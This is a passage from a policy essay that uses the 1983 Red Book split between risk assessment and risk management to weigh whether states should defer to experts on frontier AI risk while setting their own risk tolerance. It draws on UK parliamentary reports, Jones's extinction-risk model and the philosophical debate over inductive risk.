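# Separating technical AI risk assessment from decisions about acceptable risk

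## The 1983 framework and the idea of limited deference

A government regulating a danger starts with risk assessment, which means estimating what harm could occur, how likely and severe it is, and how uncertain the estimate is. It then turns to risk management, which means comparing the possible responses and choosing among them by weighing costs, benefits and values. That choice depends on risk tolerance, or how much risk a person, company or state will accept for a given benefit. The terms "risk assessment" and "risk management" took their standard form in 1983, when a committee of the US National Research Council published a report on how federal agencies judged cancer-causing chemicals.

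Governments now face the same two tasks with frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and are usually called frontier developers. Before releasing a model, they run capability tests, in which they record how far it gets with tasks such as troubleshooting a virology experiment or breaking into a practice computer network. Several have published safety frameworks, their own rules for testing models and choosing safeguards. These usually include capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt.

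Most countries have no frontier developer and little capacity to run such tests. Under one proposal, called limited deference, these countries would accept experts' findings on the technical facts but decide for themselves how much risk to bear and for what benefit. The proposal takes this division from the 1983 report, whose committee had more reservations about it than many later readers noticed.

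### Why Congress asked for the report

During the 1970s Congress passed several laws on toxic substances in the workplace and the environment. Four agencies did most of the work of regulating long-term health hazards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covered food and medicines, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covered workplaces, the Consumer Product Safety Commission covered household goods, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered pollution and pesticides. They had little evidence to work from. Fewer than 30 substances had a definite link to cancer in people, according to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators came to call the Red Book. Some 1,500 had reportedly caused cancer in animals, and laboratories had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known chemicals. For most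 of the substances the agencies had to judge, their scientists inferred the risk to people at low doses from the effects of high doses on rats and mice.

The best-known disputes were about different things. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, fell under the Delaney clause, a 1958 provision that barred food additives that cause cancer in animals. When the FDA moved to take saccharin off the market, Congress passed a special law to keep it there. Nobody knew how large the danger was. In *Risk in a Free Society*, a speech he gave as head of the EPA, Ruckelshaus (1984) cited a National Academy of Sciences estimate that daily use might cause anywhere from 0.22 to 1,144,000 cases of bladder cancer over 70 years. The evidence that asbestos was harmful was clear, and the dispute was about controlling it. Agencies responded differently to formaldehyde, a chemical in some home insulation.

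The Supreme Court added to the pressure in 1980, when it struck down OSHA's limit on benzene in workplaces. OSHA's policy was to reduce exposure to carcinogens as far as technology allowed, without asking whether existing levels posed a significant risk. Four justices concluded that the agency could regulate only if it found such a risk. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 1994) describes the ruling as a strong signal that numerical estimates were needed. Agencies now needed estimates to defend their rules in court, which gave opponents of a rule a strong reason to attack the estimate behind it. Some critics suspected officials of distorting the science to fit decisions they had already made.

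Congress ordered a study, paid for through the FDA, of whether agencies should separate the scientific work from the regulatory decision, whether a single organisation should do the assessments for all of them, and whether they should all follow uniform guidelines.

Two detailed plans for separation were already circulating. Representative William Wampler's bill, H.R. 638, would have created a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists, and its rulings on disputed scientific issues would have bound the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry body, wanted a panel of 15 part-time scientists under the National Academy of Sciences. An agency could depart from that panel's findings only by rebutting a presumption that they were valid.

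The committee that took up the questions had 14 members under Reuel Stallones of the University of Texas School of Public Health. They included a law professor, a health and safety specialist from the United Auto Workers and a representative of the chemical company American Cyanamid. They worked from October 1981 to January 1983.

### The definitions and the four steps

*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies committee's report, defines risk assessment as describing the "potential adverse health effects" of people's exposure to environmental hazards, and risk management as "the process of evaluating alternative regulatory actions and selecting among them". To select an action, officials use political, social, economic and engineering information along with the risk estimate. They also have to make value judgments, such as whether a risk is acceptable and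 whether the cost of controlling it is reasonable. These definitions therefore place the question of acceptable risk wholly within risk management.

The committee then broke assessment into four steps, each of which has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Step | What the assessor of a chemical asks | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can exposure to the substance cause cancer or another illness? | Whether a model can do something harmful, such as help to build a biological weapon |
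| Dose-response assessment | How does the number of cases rise with the dose? | How much the chance or scale of harm rises with the model's ability |
| Exposure assessment | Who meets the substance, how much of it, and for how long? | Who can use the model, how often, and behind which safeguards |
| Risk characterization | How many people are likely to fall ill, and how uncertain is that figure? | The overall likelihood and severity of harm, with the uncertainty stated |

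In risk characterization, the assessor combines the dose-response relation with the exposure figures and reports the result with its uncertainty. This step adds no new science. The committee counted qualitative statements of risk as assessment too, so its definition can include AI risk assessment, where assessors have no long record of past harms to calculate from.

An assessment can also stop after hazard identification. If a substance turns out to be harmless, the agency has nothing further to estimate. If Congress has ordered a ban on any additive that causes cancer in animals, the agency does not need to estimate how many people would fall ill. Capability thresholds in AI work similarly. A developer that promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability can act without estimating how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do.

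### A distinction in thought, with no wall between offices

Many readers thought the committee had called for a formal separation of scientists from decision-makers. The most influential of them was William Ruckelshaus, who returned to lead the EPA in 1983, replacing Anne Gorsuch. Goldstein recounts in *Risk Assessment and the Interface Between Science and Law* that, by then, the perception that the EPA was using science for political ends had eroded public confidence. In *Science, risk, and public policy*, Ruckelshaus urged care in keeping the scientific assessment of risk separate from its use in decisions. He told a Princeton audience in 1984 that the Academy's report had proposed a formal separation of the two functions within agencies.

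In its closing chapter, *Recommendations*, the National Academies committee asked agencies to "establish and maintain a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. It endorsed no particular organisational arrangement, and it opposed moving assessment outside the regulatory agencies, a move that Wampler and the industry council wanted. Frank Press, the chairman of the National Research Council, told the FDA in his covering letter that the report recommended no radical changes in organisation. Eleven years later, a second National Research Council committee restated the advice and called physical separation "inadvisable".

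The National Academies committee looked for evidence that separation works. It compared offices that both assessed and regulated, assessment units inside an agency, bodies outside it, and panels of independent scientists who reviewed an agency's work. It reported "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another". This finding does not rule out a benefit from separation, because the agencies differed in their laws, staff and history, nobody had agreed on criteria for judging them, and the members acknowledged relying especially on their own knowledge and experience.

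They had better reasons than this comparison for opposing a separate body. They thought the basic problem with risk assessment was sparse data, which moving the assessors would not fix. Assessors also need to know which controls officials are considering, because each control implies a different level of exposure and so a different estimate. Officials need to hear directly from assessors how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on the assumptions. A separate body would make both exchanges harder and would tend to deliver its assessments late.

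OSHA's history supports this to some degree. In 1970 Congress put the health experts OSHA was to rely on in a separate institute, hoping they would be less open to political influence there. By the late 1970s OSHA was doing its own assessments, partly because a court had directed it to review for itself all the studies behind a proposed standard.

The National Academies committee's most basic objection to separation was that it would not make risk assessment purely scientific. The committee warned of misunderstanding if people "misconstrue risk assessment to be a strictly scientific undertaking". Where the data run out, an assessor has to choose among several plausible assumptions, such as which mathematical curve to use for low doses, and the choice rests partly on policy. The committee called these choices risk assessment policy. A separate scientific body would have to make them too, and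 *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment* observed that the body "would then have to become politically accountable".

The members still took the line between the two activities seriously. They held that a substance's economic importance, for example, should not influence the assessment, and that even the appearance of such influence would make both the assessment and the decision less credible. To protect the line, they proposed uniform guidelines, review by independent scientists, and written assessments that give the reasons for each choice.

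Experience at the EPA soon supported their caution. Ruckelshaus conceded in the same 1984 speech that separation had proved "rather more difficult to accomplish in practice", because the assessments also involved values. In *Risk and Trust*, an early commentary, the law professor McGarity (1986) found the distinction useful for analysis. He added that once an assessment needs policy, someone has to say whose policy it will be.

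### The same words in the ISO standard

Much of industry now uses a vocabulary that divides the work at a different point. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a general risk standard, ISO 31000, which many documents on AI risk follow, including ISO's own guidance, ISO/IEC 23894. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk management as all the work of directing and controlling an organisation with regard to risk. Risk assessment is one part of it and has three stages: identification, analysis and evaluation.

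At the evaluation stage, according to SterlingNext's guide to the standard, an organisation compares its results with its own risk criteria and determines which risks require action. The 1983 committee would have classed this comparison as risk management, because it depends on what is acceptable. ISO also leaves the criteria to the organisation, whose top managers establish "the amount and type of risk that may or may not be taken".

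Suppose a government announces that it will accept a frontier developer's risk assessment but make its own decision about the risk. If "risk assessment" has its 1983 meaning, the government has accepted only an estimate. Under ISO's definition, it has also accepted the developer's judgment that the risk falls within limits the developer chose, which is the judgment the government meant to make itself. A government that wants only the estimate has to ask for the risk identification and analysis and decline the evaluation.

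### The argument for limited deference

Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A few companies and a few states hold most of the expertise on frontier AI.
2. Experts can establish the technical facts, including what the systems can do and how likely harm is, separately from questions of value.
3. Expertise on facts gives no authority over values.
4. Therefore other states should defer to the experts on the facts, and should decide for themselves how much risk to accept and for what benefit.

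In the Red Book, the National Academies committee noted that two agencies could use the same assessment of a substance and still regulate it differently under their own legal mandates. Something like this had happened with formaldehyde. In 1980 the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, to assemble a panel of government scientists, including some from the EPA, OSHA and the FDA. Scientists accepted the panel's assessment. The agencies did not then take parallel regulatory action, and the committee saw no fault in that, because different considerations often justify different responses to the same risk. With states in place of agencies, this precedent looks much like limited deference.

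The agencies in the formaldehyde case, however, supplied scientists to the panel, whereas a state with few AI specialists would be accepting findings it had no part in producing. The agencies also had staff who could read an assessment critically. Opponents of separation argued in 1983 that an agency would need such staff even if outsiders did all the assessing, and the same argument applies to a state that defers.

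The committee limited deference to outside reviewers in two ways. It would not let a panel's criticism bind an agency, because agencies must answer for their own actions. It also barred reviewers from judging any substance in which they or their employers had a substantial economic interest. Applied to AI, the second rule would keep a developer's staff from reviewing tests of their own company's models, even though they often know those models best.

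The precedent is also narrower than the proposal. The committee described how agencies under one government might share a risk estimate, and sharing one between governments needs a separate argument. The committee considered studying how other countries organised risk assessment but decided against it because it judged that political institutions differed too much for the lessons to transfer.

The concentration of expertise is the least disputed of the three premises. Training a frontier model takes computing power that few companies can afford, most of them American or Chinese, and those companies see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders do not. But deference also assumes that the people with this expertise will report what they find, even when a finding would delay a product or cost them money.

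Defenders of the division accept all three premises and want experts to estimate risks and states to decide which are acceptable. Their main critics deny premise 2, the separation of facts from values. They argue that because wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis can cause harm (a risk called inductive risk), an assessor cannot finish an estimate without judging which mistake would be worse. Advocates of public rules concede that premise 2 is false as it stands, but reply that a public body can settle the value choices openly and in advance, and that experts can then apply them much as they apply any other method.

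Those who would leave both judgments to frontier developers reject premise 3. They think the people who build and test a system understand its benefits and dangers together, and so have the strongest claim to decide how much risk is worth taking. The conclusion faces a separate problem even if every premise is true. A model released in one country can do harm in another, so a state may choose a low tolerance for risk but be unable to keep risk that low.

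## The case for the division: experts estimate, states decide

Defenders of the division first point out that few people can test a frontier model. A tester needs access to the model, often with its safeguards switched off, and enough computing power to run it thousands of times. The tester also needs specialists who can tell whether an answer about growing a virus would work in a laboratory. Most governments have none of this, so a ministry that made its own estimate would probably produce one worse than the experts', and its citizens would be less safe.

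Deciding whether to accept a risk takes different knowledge from estimating it. Suppose testers in several countries agree that a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a serious attack on a hospital network. A country with too few doctors might accept that chance to get a model that can diagnose patients, while a country with plenty of doctors might refuse. Neither would have made a technical mistake, and no further test would show either to be wrong.

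### Who has a claim to decide

The moral argument for the division is that skill in estimating a risk does not give experts the right to accept it on other people's behalf. An engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will fail at least as well as anyone living below it, but the families there would drown if it failed. Most people would say that those families, or a government that answers to them, should decide whether to accept that chance. Frontier AI exposes whole populations to risk, including those of countries that had no part in building it.

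A government's claim to speak for its citizens is imperfect. It imposes the risk even on those who voted against it, and its claim is weaker if citizens cannot remove it. But defenders of the division only need to show that a government has a better claim than the alternatives. A testing team answers to its managers and funders, and a company answers to its shareholders. Even a mediocre government usually has more of a duty to the people at risk than either.

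A visible division also protects each side from the other. If experts publish their estimate before ministers decide, a minister who wants to admit a popular product cannot quietly have the estimate lowered and must openly argue that the benefit is worth the risk. By 1983, suspicion of this kind of interference had reduced public confidence in the EPA. The division protects ministers too. An expert who announces that a model is "too dangerous to release" is combining a finding about the model with a view about how much danger is too much, and has special authority only on the finding. The expert can still argue for a ban, but with no more authority than any other citizen.

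The division is also practical because many governments can use one good estimate, much as trade law lets states choose different levels of food safety protection based on the same science. Experts revise the estimate when new test results arrive, and a more cautious government that comes in after an election can lower its risk tolerance without ordering new tests.

All this assumes that there is an expert finding to defer to. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British members of parliament, notes continuing disagreement over what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The best reply is that a state should defer to the whole range of expert opinion, including how unsure the experts say they are. A cautious state may then plan for the more pessimistic estimates in that range, but it may not pick the one expert whose estimate suits it and claim to be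 deferring to expert opinion.

### Britain's missing thresholds

Britain partly divides the work this way. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, often before release, but has no power to approve or forbid them. In a written answer in April 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan described the Institute's role as building an evidence base on the risks to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

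*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states the principle most clearly. The cross-party committee wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and that research institutions and universities would inform them. It also gave government the choice of safeguards, so elected politicians would be responsible for both parts of what the 1983 committee called risk management.

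The members then listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, the first being that nobody in government had defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. Britain therefore has an expert body that can report what a model can do, but no public standard to compare the report with. Existing capability thresholds are mostly in the companies' own safety frameworks, so a government that claims the right to set its risk tolerance but never does so leaves that decision to the companies in practice.

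Several of the other gaps concern when deference would be sensible. The Institute depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee pointed out that this does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the Institute's assessment of a model differs from the company's. The members wanted legal powers of access, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to halt deployment. They reportedly also want a regulator separate from the Institute, which would keep those who estimate the risk apart from those who enforce the decision. The 1983 committee advised against that kind of separation.

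Britain's position is also closer to that of a country without frontier AI than its reputation suggests. As the committee said, firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most frontier models, outside British jurisdiction. But Britain has its own expert institute to defer to. A country without one would have to rely on another state's institute or on the companies.

Twelve days after the committee reported, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, illustrated the division fairly well when he appeared before another committee of MPs, the Liaison Committee. He read aloud two passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned him about the pace of AI development. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee and was one of the questioners, published the exchange in *Today's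 AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They were also highly uncertain how far AI could go in building more capable AI without people. In both passages, they gave an estimate and stated their uncertainty. The Institute had also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

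The response was Burnham's own. He set out four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

- human control of AI at every level
- openness from developers about risks and incidents
- independent verification, perhaps by experts working inside the companies
- an effort to get the most benefit from AI while reducing its dangers

None of these follows from the directors' estimate alone, because a prime minister who cared more about growth or trusted the companies more could have read the same letter and proposed less.

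The exchange complicates this division in two ways. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that his position also came from conversations with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there had said intervention was needed. He was taking advice on the decision, as well as on the facts, from the firms he proposed to regulate. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had gathered on its use of AI. Such redactions matter because a state can sensibly defer to findings only if it, or somebody it trusts, can see them.

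### Two conditions for superintelligence

A much shorter document, the Statement on Superintelligence, follows the same division. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released it in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described its subject as AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, several Nobel laureates, the Duke of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

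*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are necessary, so neither scientists nor the public could lift the prohibition alone. When the statement came out, Bengio likewise said that science must determine how to design systems that cannot harm people and that the public needs "a much stronger say" in the decisions.

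The conditions are not fully separate. Scientists can measure how often a safeguard fails, but to agree that a technology is "safe" they must also have some idea of how rare failure has to be. The statement does not specify that level, or whose buy-in would count. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans alongside it, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, interpreted this generously when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", since people can reject a lack of regulation for many other reasons. The poll is useful evidence about the United States but not about countries such as Kenya or Indonesia, so a state that wants to know how much risk its own public will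 tolerate will have to survey them itself.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. Its writers come from many countries, and governments nominate an advisory panel of experts. The writers review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the available safeguards work. Like the UN's climate panel, they recommend no specific policies. Bengio therefore argues for a ban as a signatory, not as chair. The report goes to governments that want very different things from AI, and if it had called for the ban, those opposed would have had a reason to dismiss its evidence as well.

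### How much extinction risk is worth taking

All of these examples depend on a substantial question remaining after the experts have estimated the risk. If every reasonable person would respond to a given estimate in the same way, it would hardly matter who decided. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), uses a model to show how large the remaining question can be, even when the risk is human extinction.

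In Jones's model, a society chooses once whether to use an advanced AI. Using it carries a probability *d* that everyone dies immediately. If they survive, consumption per person (spending on goods and services) grows by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%. Jones measures welfare by adding up the utility, or wellbeing, of everyone alive in each year, giving less weight to later years and counting extinction as zero.

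Call welfare without the AI *W*₀, and welfare with the AI, if people survive, *W*₁. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as

(1 − *d*) × *W*₁ ≥ *W*₀

and so the highest acceptable probability of extinction is

*d*\* = 1 − *W*₀ / *W*₁

For example, if the AI would raise welfare by a quarter, *W*₀/*W*₁ is 0.8 and the society should accept up to a 20% chance of extinction. Experts estimate the chance of extinction, *d*, and the society compares it with the highest chance it should accept, *d*\*.

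To calculate *d*\*, Jones needs to know how much people value life compared with goods. American regulators and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He holds that figure fixed and varies how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists call the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

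With a coefficient of 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people already are. If today's American consumption is set to 1, utility today is 6. Jones discounts the future by 2% a year in total, half of it because people die. With these values, welfare is 350 without the AI and 550 with it, so *d*\* is 1 − 350/550, or about 36%, and a society with these preferences should accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Jones's own figure, for a coefficient just above 1, is 35%.

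With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Utility is still 6 today, but it can never exceed 7. The first doubling of consumption adds a half, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. Welfare is now 325 without the AI and about 342 with it. The highest acceptable risk drops to 4.9%, and at a coefficient of 3 it is 1.9%.

Jones repeated the calculation for an AI that also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model. He also considered an extreme case in which the AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The table gives the highest acceptable probability of extinction in each case.

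| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Every row in a column describes the same technology, with the same abilities, the same growth and the same chance of killing everyone. Suppose the world's experts agreed on a *d* of 10%. With 10% growth and no medical gains, a society in the top row should go ahead and a society in either of the other rows should refuse. More testing would not settle their disagreement, because they differ over how much a richer life is worth compared with being alive at all. Economists estimate risk aversion from how people save and buy insurance. But whether a figure drawn from household finances should govern a decision that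 risks human extinction is a moral question that a better estimate would not answer.

The weight a society gives to future generations matters just as much. In the case of infinite consumption with a coefficient of 2, Jones lowered the discount rate so that later lives counted for more. The acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with no improvement in the death rate, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But it rose from 30.4% to 91.2% when the death rate was halved, because future people would live longer too. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much weight to give future people, and AI laboratories have no special insight into the question.

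The model also gives states a reason to set their risk tolerance separately, since a single worldwide figure would be too cautious for some populations and too reckless for others. Jones observes that people who consume less gain more from growth and would accept larger risks to get it. He gives no figures for particular countries, but they can be calculated from his formula. With a coefficient of 2, a country whose people consume half as much as Americans would accept a risk of up to 10%, against 4.9% for the United States. A country whose growth rose only to 4%, perhaps because most of the profits went abroad, would accept 2.5%.

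The experts' half of the work remains important. In Jones's simpler model, a society chooses how long to use the AI, and the total risk grows each year. With logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk of extinction, it should use the AI for 40 years, run a total risk of about one in three and become 55 times richer. At an annual risk of 2%, it should never start. Jones says he made up both percentages for illustration, and current experts disagree by much more than a factor of two. An error in the estimate could therefore do as much harm as a mistake about values, which is a good reason to leave the estimating to those best at it.

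### What the model leaves out

Calculating *d*\* requires forecasts of growth and medical progress as well as value judgments. In the table, the medical forecast changes the answer about as much as any other input. With a coefficient of 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29.0%, because the ceiling on what consumption can add does not apply to longer life. A state applying the model would need expert advice on the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, and much of that advice would come from companies that profit from high forecasts. The usual description of limited deference contains little about this.

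Jones acknowledges some omissions. Spending on safety research might lower *d*, in which case it could be sensible to wait until *d* stops falling before applying the formula. The comparison also depends on how well people would do without the AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay that adds a pause option to Jones's model, finds that allowing for growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk.

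Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is far worse, because nobody would be left to recover or have descendants. A society that agrees with them would set its limit lower than the figures in the table. This weakens the case for those particular figures, but it supports the division, because it is another disagreement that experts on AI cannot settle.

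Other simplifications in the model matter more to governments. Its only harm is extinction, while most of the decisions states face concern harms that humanity would survive, such as fraud, cyberattacks or a bad outbreak of disease. The model also assumes that a single planner chooses for all of humanity and that everyone shares equally in the gains. Real states choose separately, and one state's refusal does not remove the danger if another goes ahead.

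The formula also doesn't account for how well anyone knows *d*. It uses only the average, so a firm estimate of 4% and an even spread of guesses between 0% and 8% lead to the same decision. A government could reasonably treat the two cases differently, and might wait for better evidence in the second. To do that, it needs the experts to report their full uncertainty, as the directors of the AI Security Institute did, instead of a single number.

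Finally, the model takes *d*, the probability of extinction, as given. Jones shows that people who agree on this probability can reasonably disagree about whether to accept the risk. Defenders of the division need only this point to argue that experts should not make the decision. The model has no bearing on whether experts can estimate *d* without making value judgments of their own.

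## The case against: value choices are made inside the estimate

Critics of the division argue that experts cannot estimate a probability like Jones's *d* without making moral choices. Some of the critics' best evidence comes from the same 1983 report that defenders rely on.

### Thirty-eight points of judgment

The National Academies committee listed the points in a cancer assessment where the assessor has to make a judgment, 25 in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. At many of these points the assessor can choose between competing assumptions, which the committee called "inference options". For example, the assessor has to decide whether a study that finds tumours should count for more than an equally good study that finds none, whether benign tumours should count when some probably turn malignant and others do not, and whether one positive animal study is enough or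 there should be two.

Science helps more with some of these questions than with others. Most cancer researchers accept that tumours in rats are evidence of a possible risk to people, but they are much less sure about benign tumours. These choices also affect how dangerous a chemical looks. Counting benign tumours often raises the estimate. Adding all types of tumour together can raise or lower it, because the total may reveal a weak effect across many organs or hide a strong effect on one.

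A single choice can matter a great deal. In 1981 a National Academy of Sciences study estimated how much of one nitrosamine, a type of chemical that can form in cured meat, would give cancer to one rat in a million. It used three mathematical models, each based on a different idea of how a tumour starts.

| Model | How a tumour starts | Dose causing one cancer in a million rats |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | A single event in a cell is enough | 0.03 parts per billion |
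| Multistage | A cell passes through a series of changes | 0.04 parts per billion |
| Multihit | A cell must suffer several hits | 2.7 parts per billion |

The highest dose is 90 times the lowest. Suppose an agency tolerates one cancer in a million and has to rule on a dose of 2.7 parts per billion. Under the multihit model, that dose just meets the limit. Under the one-hit model, risk at low doses is almost exactly proportional to dose, so 2.7 parts per billion would cause about 90 cancers in a million, and the agency should forbid it.

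Choosing the model that fits the experiment best doesn't solve the problem. To explain why, the committee printed five curves for the same mouse experiment on a different chemical, benzopyrene. All five may fit the mouse data equally well, but they spread far apart below the doses the mice received, where regulators need an answer.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of animals develop tumours at the highest test dose. One curve makes the risk proportional to the dose, and another makes it proportional to the square of the dose. At half the dose, the first gives 5% and the second 2.5%. In a group of 50 animals, that is two or three tumours against one or two, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the test could not reliably show which curve is right. At a thousandth of the dose, where there are no data, the first curve gives one case in 10,000 and the second gives one in 10 million,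 a thousandfold difference.

Testing animals at low doses would settle the matter in principle, but it would take an impossible number of animals. As of 1983, the largest study on record had used 24,000, and its designers aimed only to measure the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1%. Regulators often worry about risks a thousand times smaller. Even that study's data were open to interpretation. They seemed to show a dose below which one chemical caused no bladder cancer, until analysts replotted them on a finer scale and found that tumours increased with dose from the lowest dose upward.

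Most specialists would discard one of the five benzopyrene curves, on which small doses are disproportionately dangerous, because they can hardly imagine a biological mechanism for it, but several plausible curves remain. The assessor must then choose a method for converting a rat's dose into a human one, and that choice can change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35.

Where the science favours no option, an assessor may choose the one that errs towards protecting health. The committee thought assessors could do this without noticing. A scientist may regard the choice as a matter of professional judgment, while an official sees it as a decision about how cautious to be.

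This evidence shows that assessors have a great deal of discretion, but not that they must use their values to exercise it. An assessor could choose the model most likely to be true. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) points out that a scientist could even roll a die. To show that values belong in the choice, critics turn to an argument that philosophers were already debating in the 1950s.

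### How sure is sure enough

Many people had claimed that science depends on values, usually because scientists have biases or because they choose which topics to study. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought these arguments too weak. Opponents could reply that bias is a fault to correct, and that choosing a topic happens before the science begins. He looked for a value judgment in the scientific method itself, and found one in the act of accepting a hypothesis:

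1. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
5. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, so they make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner argued that people would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but would accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

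A formula makes the third step precise. Let *p* be the probability that the batch is good, *A* the harm from accepting a bad batch, and *R* the loss from rejecting a good one. Accepting is the better choice when the expected loss from rejecting exceeds the expected harm from accepting, or

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

which is the same as

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If accepting a bad batch of buckles is as bad as rejecting a good one, the tester only needs to be more than 50% sure that a batch is good. If accepting a poisoned batch of the drug is 999 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the tester needs to be more than 99.9% sure. The evidence determines this probability, *p*, but the tester has to get *A* and *R*, which measure how bad each mistake is, from somewhere else.

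Rudner believed that scientists often set this standard without thinking about it. Many call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, a threshold set by custom. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves this explicitly.

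### Report the odds and accept nothing

Jeffrey (1956) gave the best early reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and leave the value judgments to others.

Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable, to some degree, that the batch contains no active virus. A doctor about to inoculate children needs to be surer of this than a vet about to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will be using a standard that is wrong for one of them, but both can use a probability. Limited deference works the same way, with a cautious state in place of the doctor and a bolder one in place of the vet.

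Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 90% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that it looks nothing like ordinary science, in which physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws with no probability attached.

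Jeffrey was right about the final announcement, because experts who advise people with different stakes need not and should not issue one verdict for all of them. Rudner's rejoinder is also weaker than it looks, since someone can be 90% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But Rudner still has a practical point, because anyone who publishes "90%" has decided to stop checking the figure, and how much checking is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wrong figure.

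His remedy also requires a probability to report. For the nitrosamine, an assessor might average the one-hit and multihit models. At 2.7 parts per billion, equal weights give a risk of about 45 in a million, while a weight of one in ten on the one-hit model gives about 10 in a million. The weights matter more than anything else in the calculation, and assessors can't determine them with any affordable experiment. An honest assessor could still set them by asking only which model is more likely to be true. That would be a scientific guess, possibly a poor one, but not a moral choice, a distinction critics of the division sometimes overlook.

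### Three readings of the same slides

Jeffrey's reply works best at the end of an investigation, when the scientist writes down the conclusion. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who coined the term "inductive risk", applied it only to the final verdict on a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists run the same risk earlier, whenever they choose a method, classify a piece of data or adopt a background assumption. Her examples came from research on dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals.

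Setting the standard for statistical significance is a value choice. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. For dioxin, false alarms lead to needless costs for industry, while missed effects lead to illness. Using more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

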